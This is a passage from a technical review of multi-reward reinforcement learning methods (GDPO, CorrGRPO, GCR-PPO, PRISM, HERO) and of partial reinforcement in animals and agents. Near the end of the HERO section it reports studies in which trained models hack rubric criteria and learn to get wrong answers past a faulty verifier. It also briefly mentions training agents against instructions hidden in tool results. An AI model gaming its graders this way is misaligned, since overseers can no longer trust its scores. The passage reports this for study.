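The last row shows the alternative that Liu and colleagues recommend, a *conditioned reward*, which gives the reward for brevity only if the answer is also correct. Short answers then earn more reward on average only if they are correct more than half as often as long ones. On easy problems they usually are, so the policy still learns to give short answers there. Li and colleagues multiplied their rewards for diversity and quality for a similar reason.

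Conditioning the reward raised the AIME accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-7B trained with GDPO from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the untrained model's 55.4 percent. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent, still far below the untrained model's 85.6 percent. GRPO gained less, reaching 53.3 percent accuracy with 29.2 percent of its answers over the limit, and its accuracy fell slightly on some easier tests. Lowering the weight also had a more predictable effect with the conditioned reward, as each reduction led to more overlong answers.

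One drawback of conditioning the length reward on correctness is that the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, because all the answers get zero for both length and correctness. An unconditioned length reward would still distinguish short answers from long ones, but on a hard problem the designer doesn't want the policy to learn to prefer short answers.

Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write programs with a reward for passing tests and a conditioned length reward, and then added a reward for running without errors. On the programming problems in CodeContests, adding the error reward to GDPO cut the share of programs with errors from 13.2 to 2.5 percent, while the share of tests passed stayed at about 66 percent. The model trained using GRPO with the same three rewards passed as many tests but produced more errors and more overlong answers. The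 differences between the two methods were small compared with the effect of adding the error reward.

### Changing only the size of the update

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, September 2026) examines the standard deviation of the total reward, which GRPO divides by. The variance of the total is the sum of all the rewards' variances and covariances. In an example with four attempts and three rewards, two of the rewards are almost perfectly correlated, and the third is large and nearly unrelated to them. The large reward's variance makes up 91.1 percent of the sum, so it almost completely determines the size of the advantages.

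Their method leaves the total reward as it is and replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations:

advantage = (total reward − group mean) / √(sum of all correlations between rewards)

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1, so the denominator is √2 for two independent rewards and 2 for two identical ones. Counting the same reward twice therefore doesn't double the update.

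The large reward still dominates under this method, because the method multiplies every GRPO advantage in a group by the same positive number, as an appendix to *CorrGRPO* proves. In the example, that number is about 1.7, and the large reward's correlation with the advantage is still 0.98. The method changes the size of a group's update but not its direction. It can change the direction of the update for a whole batch, since some groups now count for more than others.

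With one reward, the denominator is 1 and CorrGRPO is identical to Dr. GRPO. Part of any benefit could therefore come from leaving out the usual division, and a comparison with Dr. GRPO would help to show whether it does. The main experiments compare CorrGRPO with GRPO and, on programming tasks, with GDPO.

Hu and colleagues trained four Qwen models on a weighted sum of seven rewards, including rewards for valid syntax, passing every test and running quickly. CorrGRPO had the highest average success rate over four sets of problems at every model size. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the average was 51.5 percent, compared with 48.9 for GDPO, 47.3 for GRPO and 47.6 without training.

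They also trained agents to complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the results of tool calls. On a measure that combines both goals, a small model scored 89.6 percent with CorrGRPO and 60.1 percent with GRPO, but a larger one scored 79.6 percent with CorrGRPO and 80.3 percent with GRPO. Combining CorrGRPO with GDPO lowered the average on programming from 48.9 to 48.2 percent. That isn't surprising, because the combination only multiplies all of GDPO's advantages in a batch by the same number.

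### Robots and the designer's ratios

Robot designers often want some rewards to have more influence than others, so methods that give every reward the same influence may not suit them. The reward for a walking robot typically combines task rewards, such as one for keeping to a target speed, with small penalties for jerky movements or high motor forces. The penalties are meant to make the robot move sensibly without interfering with the task. If the advantages for a task reward have a standard deviation of 5 and those for a penalty have a standard deviation of 0.1, scaling both to the same standard deviation would make the penalty as influential as the task reward.

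*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides all the components by the same number, the standard deviation of their sum. The combined advantage then has a variance of 1, and the ratio of 50 to 1 stays the same.

They deal with conflicts between rewards by a separate step. Their method, GCR-PPO, predicts the future value of each reward separately and calculates a separate update for each. If the update for a penalty, g_P, points partly against the update for the task, g_T, the method removes the opposing part:

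g_P ← g_P − (g_P · g_T / |g_T|²) × g_T

For example, if the task update is (1, 0) and the penalty update is (−0.5, 0.5), the penalty update becomes (0, 0.5). It no longer slows progress on the task, but it can still change the policy in ways that don't affect the task. When two task rewards or two penalties conflict, the method adjusts both.

On 13 standard simulated tasks, GCR-PPO earned 4.6 percent more reward than PPO on average and did better on 10 of them. The gain was statistically significant on four tasks, and the loss was significant on one. Gains tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicts between rewards.

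Munn and colleagues then added rewards for style, such as a long stride or low hips, to a running task and a throwing task. The average gains were 79.7 percent for running and 2.6 percent for throwing. The average gain across all 15 tasks was 9.5 percent, more than half of it from running. When they treated task rewards and penalties as equally important in conflicts, the overall gain fell to 1.9 percent and throwing became much worse.

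A higher average reward didn't always mean more reliable learning. On a task in which a humanoid robot had to walk and handle objects, the average reward rose from 23.5 to 33.1, but its standard deviation across ten seeds rose from 3.8 to 11.4. Munn and colleagues list this greater variation as a limitation of the method, along with the extra computation, which lengthened training by up to 54 percent.

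### Combining policies instead of rewards

In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (July 2026), Liang, Zhong and colleagues argue that no way of adding rewards is satisfactory, because conflicting rewards compete within the same update and produce a compromise however the designer scales them. They also argue that reward weights are an unreliable way to control the outcome, which fits the experiments with the length reward.

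The PRISM method trains a *positive policy* for each reward and one *negative policy* that learns to produce answers failing on any of them. A language model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. To choose each token, PRISM adds the positive policies' logits and subtracts the negative policy's logits, with each policy's logits multiplied by a weight.

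Suppose the correctness policy makes token A twice as likely as token B, while the format policy makes B four times as likely as A. If we ignore the negative policy, equal weights of 0.5 make B about 1.4 times as likely as A. Weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for format make A about 1.3 times as likely as B. The user can choose these weights after training, but changing a reward weight requires retraining. In a tool-calling test with three rewards, raising one policy's weight to 0.55 and setting the others to 0.25 improved the measure used to train that policy.

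*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* reports the largest gains on science questions, where the rewards were for accuracy and format. The overall score averages how often answers had the right format, how often they were correct, and how often they were both.

| Model | Best method that adds or multiplies rewards | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 63.3 | 71.3 |
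| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 68.7 | 69.3 |

The 71.3 appears to be a mistake. The paper's own figures for format, accuracy and both together give an overall score of about 65.9, which would reduce the gain from 8.0 points to 2.6. The large gain on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B came mostly from format. On the harder of the two question sets, 81.3 percent of PRISM's answers were correctly formatted, compared with at most 27.7 percent for the other methods, while its accuracy was 33.0 percent, compared with at most 30.8 percent. On tool calling, PRISM and GDPO performed about equally well.

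The separation between the policies is also incomplete. To save memory, PRISM uses one network for all of them and selects the policy by adding a short learned prefix to the input. Updates for each reward still change the shared weights, so the rewards can interfere with each other. Replacing the separate positive policies with a single one lowered tool-calling accuracy only from 36.2 to 34.4 percent.

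PRISM also needs a lot of computation and memory for each token, and both grow with the number of rewards plus one, in training and in use. With three rewards, it came close to its final performance after about 3,000 steps, while the other methods needed more than 6,000. But each of its steps ran four policies, so it may not have used less computation overall.

### When unequal variances are the right choice

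Unequal variances are appropriate when some rewards matter more than others, as with the robot's penalties. Ichihara and colleagues give safety and style as another example, and suggest scaling the rewards first and then multiplying each by a chosen weight. If the scaled rewards are independent and have equal variance, weights of 3 and 1 make the more important reward account for 90 percent of the variance of the advantage. This lets the designer choose the balance between rewards, which would otherwise depend on the units of the scores.

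Rewards should also have different weights if some are more accurate than others. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, and the style scores of all the answers differ by about 0.01, only because of grader errors. In a plain sum, the style score contributes less than a tenth of a percent of the variance. Scaling both rewards to the same variance within the group raises the style score's share to half, and that half is all noise. GRPO's division similarly magnified the tiny differences between equally good essays.

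Fixed scales, measured once before training, avoid amplifying such small differences and preserve the designer's ratios. With them, a reward also comes to have little influence on training once the policy earns it nearly every time. That is fine for a formatting rule but may not be for safety, where rare failures matter most. GDPO's heavy penalty for the one bad attempt in a group would be an advantage there.

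None of these scaling rules identifies the more reliable reward, because a noisy reward and an informative one can have the same variance. The designer has to decide which to trust, and this is easiest when one reward comes from an exact verifier and the other from a reward model. A method called HERO combines such a pair.

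## Combining an exact pass/fail checker with a graded reward model

An exact verifier seldom passes a wrong answer, but it fails many right ones and can't rank answers that get the same mark. A reward model can rank any two answers, but it often gives wrong ones high scores. HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), which researchers at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison released in October 2025, bases the main reward on the verifier's result and uses the reward model for small adjustments.

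### What each grader gets wrong

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested several graders on 750 answers from three language models to 250 mathematics problems. Many of the problems have answers that are hard to check automatically, such as lists or formulas. *Precision* is the share of passed answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of right answers that pass. The last column gives J, which is recall minus the share of wrong answers that pass. Random grading errors shrink the learning signal by this factor.

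| Grader | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers passed | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule-based verifier | 97.5% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Math-Verify, standard library | 96.1% | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Math-Verify, version in verl | 100% | 68.4% | 0% | 0.68 |
| Language model trained to check answers | 89.3% | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| Reward model, passing scores of 1 or more | 67.7% | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
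| Reward model, passing scores of 7 or more | 78.5% | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

verl is an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models. When the rules reject a correct answer, it is usually because of how the answer is written. For example, the standard library rejected an answer that gave the two correct solutions in the opposite order.

The best verifier gives better pass/fail marks than the reward model does at any threshold tested. But the figures imply that about 52 percent of the 750 answers were correct, so about a quarter of the answers the verifier marked wrong were actually correct. A reward model could help by ranking those answers above the incorrect ones.

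The paper is unclear about which version of Math-Verify the training used. Its results tables list the version in verl, but its appendix lists the standard library, which missed about 60 percent of the correct answers.

### Separate ranges for passes and failures

For each problem, HERO splits the group of attempts into those that passed and those that failed. It then rescales the reward model's scores separately in each part:

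failed: −α + 2α × (s − min) / (max − min)

passed: 1 − β + 2β × (s − min) / (max − min)

Here s is the reward model's score for an attempt, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores among attempts with the same mark. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05 for easily checked problems, so failed attempts get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and passed attempts get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. They used 0.1 for other problems.

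Suppose one of four answers passes. The last two columns show the advantages under GRPO, including its division by the standard deviation.

| Answer | Verifier | Reward model's score | HERO's reward | Advantage, verifier alone | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 4 | 0.95 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| B | Fail | 6 | 0.05 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| C | Fail | 3 | −0.01 | −0.58 | −0.59 |
| D | Fail | 1 | −0.05 | −0.58 | −0.69 |

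C's score is two-fifths of the way from the lowest failed score to the highest, so its reward is −0.05 + 0.4 × 0.1 = −0.01. A is the only answer that passed, so it gets the lowest reward in its range. B has the highest score, but its reward is still lower than A's because it failed. If α + β < 1, a failed answer's reward is always lower than a passed answer's.

This protection also limits how much HERO can correct the verifier's mistakes. If B is a correct answer in an unusual format, training still makes it less likely, though by slightly less than before.

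HERO makes a bigger difference if A fails too, because the verifier alone would then give every answer 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the group. HERO gives the four answers 0.01, 0.05, −0.01 and −0.05, so training makes answers like B more likely. That helps if B is right or nearly right. If all four are equally wrong, the policy learns to write the kind of wrong answer the reward model scores highest. A conditioned reward like the one in *GDPO* avoids this risk by giving such a group no signal.

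HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely:

weight = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−5(σ − σ̄)))

σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for one problem, and σ̄ is its running average over problems. The weight is 1.25 for an average problem, 1.89 if σ is half a point above average, and 0.61 if it is half a point below. HERO multiplies every reward in the group by this weight. (The appendix gives a wider range, from 0.4 to 3, and a steeper slope.) Like the variance filter in *RAGEN-2*, this assumes that a wide spread marks a problem with something to teach, but a reward model's scores can also vary because of its own errors.

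### Results

Tao and colleagues first briefly trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, to imitate 2,000 of its own correct solutions. They then trained it on 2,000 problems per run, with eight attempts per problem. The reward model was AceMath-7B-RM, which specialises in mathematics. The table shows average scores on four tests with easily checked answers and on two others marked by GPT-4o.

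| Training problems | Reward | Easily checked tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after the warm-up) | | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easily checked | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easily checked | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easily checked | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
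| Half of each | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Half of each | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO had the best average in every comparison. With easily checked problems, it also seemed to need much less training. Its accuracy on MATH-500 passed 80 percent by step 30, while training with the verifier alone took about 300 steps. But HERO's curve starts at 72.8 percent and the verifier-only curve at 69.2 percent, even though both runs began from the same model, so part of the gap was there before any learning.

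The gains were much smaller on hard-to-check problems. Tao and colleagues chose these by generating solutions and keeping the problems whose solutions failed the verifier, so some may have been hard to solve rather than hard to check. In either case, the verifier would have failed whole groups of attempts. Training on its pass/fail scores alone left the model slightly worse on the easily checked tests than it was after the warm-up.

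Training on the reward model alone was unstable on these problems. In a separate experiment, the average reward score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75 percent at step 50 to almost zero. Accuracy also collapsed on a mixture of problems, but not on easily checked ones. The results table lists a MATH-500 score of 79.6 for reward-model training on hard-to-check problems, presumably measured before accuracy collapsed, so the table understates this risk. That score and those on the other three easily checked benchmarks are identical to the scores for mixed training, which looks like a copying error.

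A second model, OctoThinker-8B, also improved more with HERO than with either reward alone, by 2.0 to 5.6 points over the better of the two. However, on HardVerify-Math, one of the two harder tests, Qwen trained on easily checked problems scored 12.2 points higher with HERO than with the verifier, while OctoThinker trained on the same kind of problems scored 3.2 points lower. Tao and colleagues seem to have trained only one model per setting (the eight seeds they mention are for sampling answers), so it's hard to tell how reliably the method works.

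### Which parts of HERO matter

Tao and colleagues then changed one part at a time, training Qwen3-4B-Base on easily checked problems. The last column covers only HardVerify-Math, so HERO's score there is 73.2 rather than the 66.3 it averaged over both harder tests.

| Version | Easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| No graded scores | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Graded scores for passed answers only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
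| Graded scores for failed answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Ranges of ±0.1 instead of ±0.05 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| Ranges of ±0.2 | 59.4 | 68.6 |
| No weighting by variance | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Reward model with 72 billion weights instead of 7 billion | 62.8 | 71.4 |
| Best weighted sum of the two rewards | 58.7 | 61.4 |

HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, and each model answered each problem once, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 4 points. The 11-point gain from adding graded scores is probably real, but most of the smaller differences on this test could be due to chance, including those from weighting and from the reward model's size.

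Grading the failed answers helped more than grading the passed ones. Tao and colleagues think this is because there are many ways to be wrong, so failed answers offer more to learn from. Another possible reason is that the verifier failed many right answers but passed almost no wrong ones, so the reward model had more mistakes to make up for among the failed answers.

The best range depended on the problems. On a mix of problems that were easy and hard to check, ±0.1 did better than ±0.05 or ±0.2. Simply adding the two rewards did no better than the verifier alone at any of the three weights tested, so keeping passes and failures apart seems to matter.

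In the median group, the reward model had a 92 percent chance of scoring a randomly chosen passed answer above a randomly chosen failed one. In 13.7 percent of groups, its ranking was close to random. But HERO never uses this ability, because the verifier already separates passes from failures. HERO depends on how well the reward model ranks answers that got the same mark, which these figures don't measure.

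### What dividing by the standard deviation would undo

HERO limits the reward model's influence by using narrow ranges. If GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, this limit disappears in any group whose answers all passed or all failed. In the group where all four answers failed, the rewards of 0.05, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.05 have a standard deviation of 0.036. Dividing by it gives advantages of +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39, which are as large as in an ordinary group. Setting α to 0.2 or 0.001 would give the same advantages.

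When every response in a group fails, HERO produces the same advantages that GRPO would compute from the reward model's own scores, because HERO only shifts and stretches those scores and GRPO removes any shift or stretch. The verifier therefore protects the policy in groups that contain both passing and failing responses, but the reward model alone determines the advantages when all of them fail.

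The division would also cancel the weighting in every group, because the weight only stretches the rewards.

Tao and colleagues trained HERO with GRPO in verl, and they don't mention the division in their lists of settings. The verl documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* describes switching off the division as one of three changes that turn ordinary GRPO into Dr. GRPO. HERO therefore probably used the division, unless its designers changed the setting without reporting it.

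In that case, the weighting could not have caused the gains of 1.2 and 3.8 points in the table, and chance could explain both. Alternatively, the researchers may have applied the weight to the advantages after the division. Their heading for this step is "Variance-aware advantage reweighting", although their formula multiplies the rewards.

The results on hard-to-check problems fit the idea that HERO divided by each group's standard deviation. If it did, and most groups failed completely, HERO would have been nearly the same as training on the reward model alone, which is consistent with its scores being only 1.7 and 2.8 points higher. It should then also have had some risk of the same collapse. The published training curves for HERO cover only easily checked problems, so they can't confirm this.

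Without the division, the reward model's influence would stay small. The group with no passes would have less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the group with one pass, so its update would be correspondingly smaller. The weighting would also work as intended. But rescaling each group's scores to a fixed range would still exaggerate trivial differences, because scores of 3.00 and 3.01 would be as far apart as 1 and 6.

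One compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The documentation for Hugging Face's TRL, another training library, describes this option. It would put all the updates on a common scale while preserving the narrow ranges and the weights. The HERO paper does not report testing it.

### Other ways to use a gate, and how gates fail

*VeriGate* (2026) restricts the graded scores further, using scores for individual steps only when the verifier provides no learning signal. Mixed groups therefore learn from exact marks alone. When the step scores were the whole reward, they rose quickly but the policy got hardly any more answers right. With the restriction, step scores and the number of right answers rose together. This suggests that a flawed grader can be useful in uniform groups if right answers are still rewarded in mixed groups, which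 is somewhat reassuring about HERO.

Another approach is to improve the checker instead of adding a second reward. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the large language model GPT-OSS-120B reached 95 percent agreement on 168 test cases for verifiers. Training with a strong model-based verifier instead of rules mattered most on problems whose answers are hard to check. In the HERO experiments with easily checked training problems, replacing the rule-based verifier with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the score on the two harder tests from 57.1 to 62.5, more than half of the way to HERO's 66.3. It made no difference on the easily checked tests, where the score was 58.1.

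Tao and colleagues suggest that other checkers could serve as the gate, including program tests, safety rules and a language model that marks answers against a rubric (a list of criteria). They tested only mathematics, where verifiers are unusually precise, and a rubric is riskier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. A stronger verifier didn't fix this, because the rubric left out important ways for an answer to be bad. The trained model improved mainly on criteria that can be met by including something, such as completeness. HERO would give a complete but poor answer nearly the full reward if it used a rubric like that as its gate.

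A gate can also fail because the policy learns to get wrong answers past it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO and a faulty verifier to train a model that already exploited the fault in 56.2 percent of the answers that passed. During training, the share of answers that passed rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. All five seeds showed the same pattern.

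HERO could do little to stop this in mixed groups. Even if the reward model gave the trick answer its lowest score, that answer's reward would only drop to 0.95, while an honest answer that failed would get at most 0.05. Once every answer in a group passes, however, the reward model would decide the whole update, and a good one could steer the policy back towards right answers, provided the policy still produced some.

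## Animals rewarded only some of the time, and what carries over to trained agents

HERO, like most of the methods described so far, is designed so that the policy learns something from every attempt. Animal trainers, by contrast, often give a dog a treat only some of the time once it reliably sits on command, because it will then keep sitting for longer if the treats stop. Psychologists call this *partial reinforcement*, and they call rewarding the behaviour every time *continuous reinforcement*. *Extinction* is the decline of a behaviour once the rewards stop. It is slower after partial reinforcement, a finding known as the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper that connects reinforcement learning with therapy for autism, gives the usual advice based on this effect, which is to teach a behaviour quickly with continuous reward and then make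 it last with unpredictable reward.

An artificial agent that was rewarded for every success in training may get no rewards once it is in use. Like an animal, it might carry on anyway if it had learned that good work sometimes goes unrewarded. Randomly withholding some rewards in training would then be an easy way to make it robust, provided that the effect is dependable in animals and that agents learn in whatever way produces it.

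### Blinks, pecks and paid letter-counting

Lloyd Humphreys reported an early demonstration in people in 1939. He taught them to blink at a light by following it with a puff of air to the eye. One group got the puff after every light and another after a random half of the lights. Both groups learned to blink, but the second kept blinking longer after the puffs stopped. A puff of air in the eye is unpleasant, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the pleasure of a reward. Hilton's doctoral thesis (1967) describes Humphreys's experiments as an important stimulus for the work that followed, most of which used animals.

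B. F. Skinner came across partial reinforcement around 1930, when he ran short of food pellets one Saturday afternoon and began to reward his rats' lever presses at most once a minute. To his surprise, they pressed more. Ferster and Skinner (1957), in *Schedules of Reinforcement*, reported a much larger project, mostly on pigeons that pecked a key for food, with about 70,000 hours of recordings and a quarter of a billion responses. On a *variable-interval* schedule, a pigeon got food for its first peck after an unpredictable wait. On one such schedule, the wait averaged seven minutes and could last about 45 minutes. After 252 hours of this, one pigeon pecked 1.25 to 1.5 times a second for seven hours, or 525 to 630 pecks per reward on average.

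That shows how much work a few rewards can sustain, but it isn't extinction, because the food kept coming. Ferster and Skinner say that their extinction records after this kind of schedule came mainly from equipment failures, not from a systematic study. A 1975 textbook by Hilgard and Bower reports that pigeons often peck more than 10,000 times after the food stops. At the pace of the pigeon above, 10,000 pecks would take about two hours, so the pigeon would miss only the 16 to 19 rewards it would have earned in that time if the food had continued.

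In *Intermittent Reinforcement and the Persistence of Behavior*, Hogarth and Villeval (2010) tested the effect on 210 people, mostly students in Lyon, who counted letters in meaningless text. Each two-minute period contained up to four counting tasks. The first 15 periods were compulsory. After that, people could leave at any time, and starting another period cost them one point. One group earned a point for each correct answer in every period. The other groups earned three points per correct answer, but only in one period out of three, either at regular intervals or at random. All payment stopped without warning after period 20, and the experiment ended after period 35.

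| | Every period paid | Every third period paid | A random third paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left before payment stopped | 20% | 25% | 36% |
| Stayed until the end | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| Average last period | 23.2 | 26.4 | 25.5 |
| Standard deviation of last period | 4.0 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Average number of correct answers | 66.9 | 84.3 | 80.8 |
| Average points earned, on a common scale | 37.3 | 33.4 | 35.7 |

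(The correct answers come from the 106 people for whom the researchers had full records.)

Among people still working at period 20, those on regular intermittent pay worked an estimated 5.6 periods longer than those who had been paid every time, and those on random pay worked 6.6 periods longer. By then, people on regular intermittent pay had earned an average of about 42 points on the common scale, the same as those paid every time, so higher pay doesn't explain their persistence. Those on random pay had earned more, about 47 points, perhaps because less able people had already left, so higher earnings might explain some of their persistence.

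Random pay also made more people quit early, an effect missing from the usual advice about partial reinforcement. Others stayed to the end, so behaviour became less consistent. Everyone who stayed past period 20 paid a point per period and got nothing for it. The groups on intermittent pay gave more correct answers but earned slightly less, although chance might explain the difference in earnings.

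### Three explanations

Psychologists disagree about what causes this effect, and the cause determines whether an artificial agent should show it too. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) reviews the main theories.

In Abram Amsel's *frustration theory*, an animal that expects food and gets none becomes frustrated. Under partial reinforcement it comes to expect this frustration, but it sometimes responds anyway and gets food, so the frustration becomes a signal to respond. During extinction the animal is frustrated all the time, and the frustration keeps it responding. An animal that always got food has never earned any while frustrated, so frustration only disrupts its responding. The theory also explains why animals run down a maze faster after missing an expected reward.

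E. J. Capaldi's *sequential theory* explains persistence using only memory. If a rat gets nothing on two trials and food on the third, it still remembers the two failures when the food arrives, so it learns that responding after two failures can bring food. The order of the rewards therefore matters as well as their number. A rat fed on every second trial never experiences two failures in a row. If another rat is fed on a random half of 100 trials, its longest run of failures will typically be about six, and it will have learned to respond after runs of most lengths up to that. It should therefore keep responding for longer once the food stops, even though both rats got the same number of rewards. *Avian Emotions*, a review of research on birds, gives a similar explanation for trials that are seconds or a few minutes apart, when the memory of one trial can last until the next.

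Randy Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed in 2000 that animals estimate how often rewards come and stop responding when the current gap is too long by comparison. Suppose an animal gives up after missing ten expected rewards. That takes 10 trials if every trial used to be rewarded, 20 if half were, and 100 if one in ten were. The partially rewarded animal takes longer to detect the change, but it is no more persistent when persistence is measured in missed rewards. *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2025) contrasts this kind of theory, in which animals learn the pattern of events around them, with the older view that they link events that occur close together.

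Some newer results favour the theories about unrewarded trials over the one about reward rates. In *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials* (2019), rats trained with partial reward for one signal were slower to stop responding to it, and they also persisted when it appeared together with another signal. The paper concludes that the effect comes from what rats learn on unrewarded trials, not from the chance of reward on each trial. *Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* reports that the effect is weaker if time passes between training and extinction. Fading memories could explain this, but so could a fading estimate of the reward rate.

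### When partial reward weakens behaviour

The effect is also less dependable than the advice to trainers suggests. According to Hilton, researchers could easily reproduce it when animals had to act to get a reward, but had great difficulty showing it when animals only learned that a signal predicted a reward. This doesn't weaken the analogy much, because artificial agents act to get their rewards.

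John Nevin's behavioural momentum theory is a more serious challenge. It holds that behaviour rewarded more often is harder to disrupt, much as a heavier object is harder to stop. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013) describes how Nevin reconciled this with evidence that behaviour rewarded only some of the time lasts longer once rewards stop. In his account, partial reinforcement weakens the behaviour because there are fewer rewards, but it also makes the end of the rewards harder to notice. Behaviour lasts longer only if the second effect is larger. The same paper cites a study of tree planters who were less productive when their pay followed a partial schedule, in some cases even when that schedule paid more on average.

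Results are most contradictory when the same individual gets both kinds of training. Lowe and colleagues compare two such experiments. In the first, by Kruse and Overmier, rats heard either a tone or a clicker and then chose between two levers. Ten presses on the correct lever always brought food after one sound, but only half the time after the other. When the food stopped, the rats kept choosing correctly for longer after the sound that had meant food half the time. In the second, by Svartdal, people saw one of two colours and had to enter a two-button sequence in reverse. They were always told they were right after one colour but only sometimes after the other. When this feedback stopped, they persisted longer with the colour that had always brought it, the opposite of the usual effect.

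Lowe and colleagues built a model that produces both results. It learns to expect a missing reward as well as a reward, and either expectation can drive a choice. In the rats' task, each sound had its own lever, so the expectation of no food became tied to the partially rewarded lever. Once the food stopped, the rats expected none after either sound, which made them more likely to choose that lever. That choice was still right after one sound but was now wrong after the other. In Svartdal's task, both colours called for the same response, so the expectation of no feedback couldn't favour one colour.

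Modern training is more like these mixed experiments than like Humphreys's separate groups. One language model trains on thousands of problems, some of which it solves nearly every time and others only occasionally. So even if agents learned exactly as animals do, it isn't clear that partial reward would make them persist.

### A simple learner predicts the opposite

The simplest kind of artificial learner doesn't show the effect at all. It keeps one number, V, as its estimate of how much reward a behaviour brings. After each trial it moves V part of the way towards the reward it just received:

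V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward and α is the step size. If α is 0.1 and every trial gives a reward of 1, V rises to 1. If a random half of the trials give 1 and the rest give 0, V settles at around 0.5. When rewards stop, r is always 0, so each trial multiplies V by 0.9. Suppose the learner gives up when V falls below 0.1. That takes 22 unrewarded trials if V starts at 1, and 16 if it starts at 0.5.

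The partially rewarded learner gives up sooner, which is the opposite of the animal result. When reward comes half the time, V fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a lucky streak might leave it at 0.73, and the learner would then take 19 trials to give up. Even a luckier streak would never make it outlast the other learner, because V can never rise above 1. If both learners instead gave up when V had halved, both would stop after seven trials.

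The gap also closes if the rarer rewards are larger. A learner that gets 2 points half the time has an average V of 1, so it keeps going about as long after rewards stop as one that gets 1 point every time. In Hogarth and Villeval's experiment, people on intermittent pay likewise earned three times as much in the periods that counted. If people learned this way, those on intermittent pay would stay at most about two periods longer than the others, and only because period 20 always paid, which raised their estimates just before payment stopped. The estimated differences were 5.6 and 6.6 periods, so people evidently did something other than average their recent pay.

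### Policies trained by trial and error

The policy-gradient methods used for language models have even less in common with the animals. Randomly withholding half of the rewards for right answers has the same effect as a verifier that marks half of them wrong. Which rewards are withheld doesn't depend on what the policy did, so withholding them only adds noise. By the earlier formula for random marking errors, this triples the number of attempts needed at a success rate of 50 percent and multiplies it by 11 at 90 percent.

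Trained agents may also not show extinction, which partial reward slows in animals. If rewards stop completely, all the attempts in a GRPO group score the same, so the rewards no longer change the policy. Other policy-gradient methods may still change the policy at random, but their average update is zero because no action earns more than any other. The policy therefore doesn't systematically move away from the trained behavior, even if every success earned a reward in training.

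This changes if acting is penalised, as with the one-point penalty in the letter-counting experiment. Stopping then earns more than continuing, and the policy gradually learns to stop. How long this takes depends partly on how strongly the policy initially favoured acting, because a policy that almost never stops has few chances to learn that stopping is better. Withholding half the rewards in training would usually leave the policy with a weaker preference for acting after the same number of attempts, so it would tend to stop sooner, as the simple learner does.

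Another reason most language models don't lose a trained behaviour in this way is that their weights stay fixed after training, so missing rewards can't change them. A coding agent may still abandon an approach after several failed tests, but it does so because the failures appear in the text it is working from.

Persistence without reward differs from the robustness that designers usually want. Of the three senses of robustness set out at the start, such persistence is closest to behaviour that holds up when conditions change. A robot that still picks up a box under new lighting is robust in this sense, and its task is still worth doing. A coding agent that runs the same failing command 200 times is also persistent, but its designers would rather it stopped, tried something else or asked for help.

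### Agents that infer whether rewards have stopped

The analogy makes more sense for an agent that remembers its recent rewards and uses them to work out what situation it is in. Suppose an agent knows that each success earned a reward with probability p, and that rewards may also have stopped for good. After n unrewarded successes in a row,

odds that rewards have stopped = starting odds × 1/(1 − p)ⁿ

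If an agent used to be rewarded for every success, one unrewarded success is enough to show that rewards have stopped, but if it was rewarded for only half of them, each unrewarded success only doubles the odds that rewards have stopped. The table compares the simple learner described above with an agent that starts with odds of 1 to 100 that rewards have stopped and gives up when it is 95 percent sure they have.

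| Chance of reward in training | Misses before the simple learner gives up | Misses before the inferring agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 1 |
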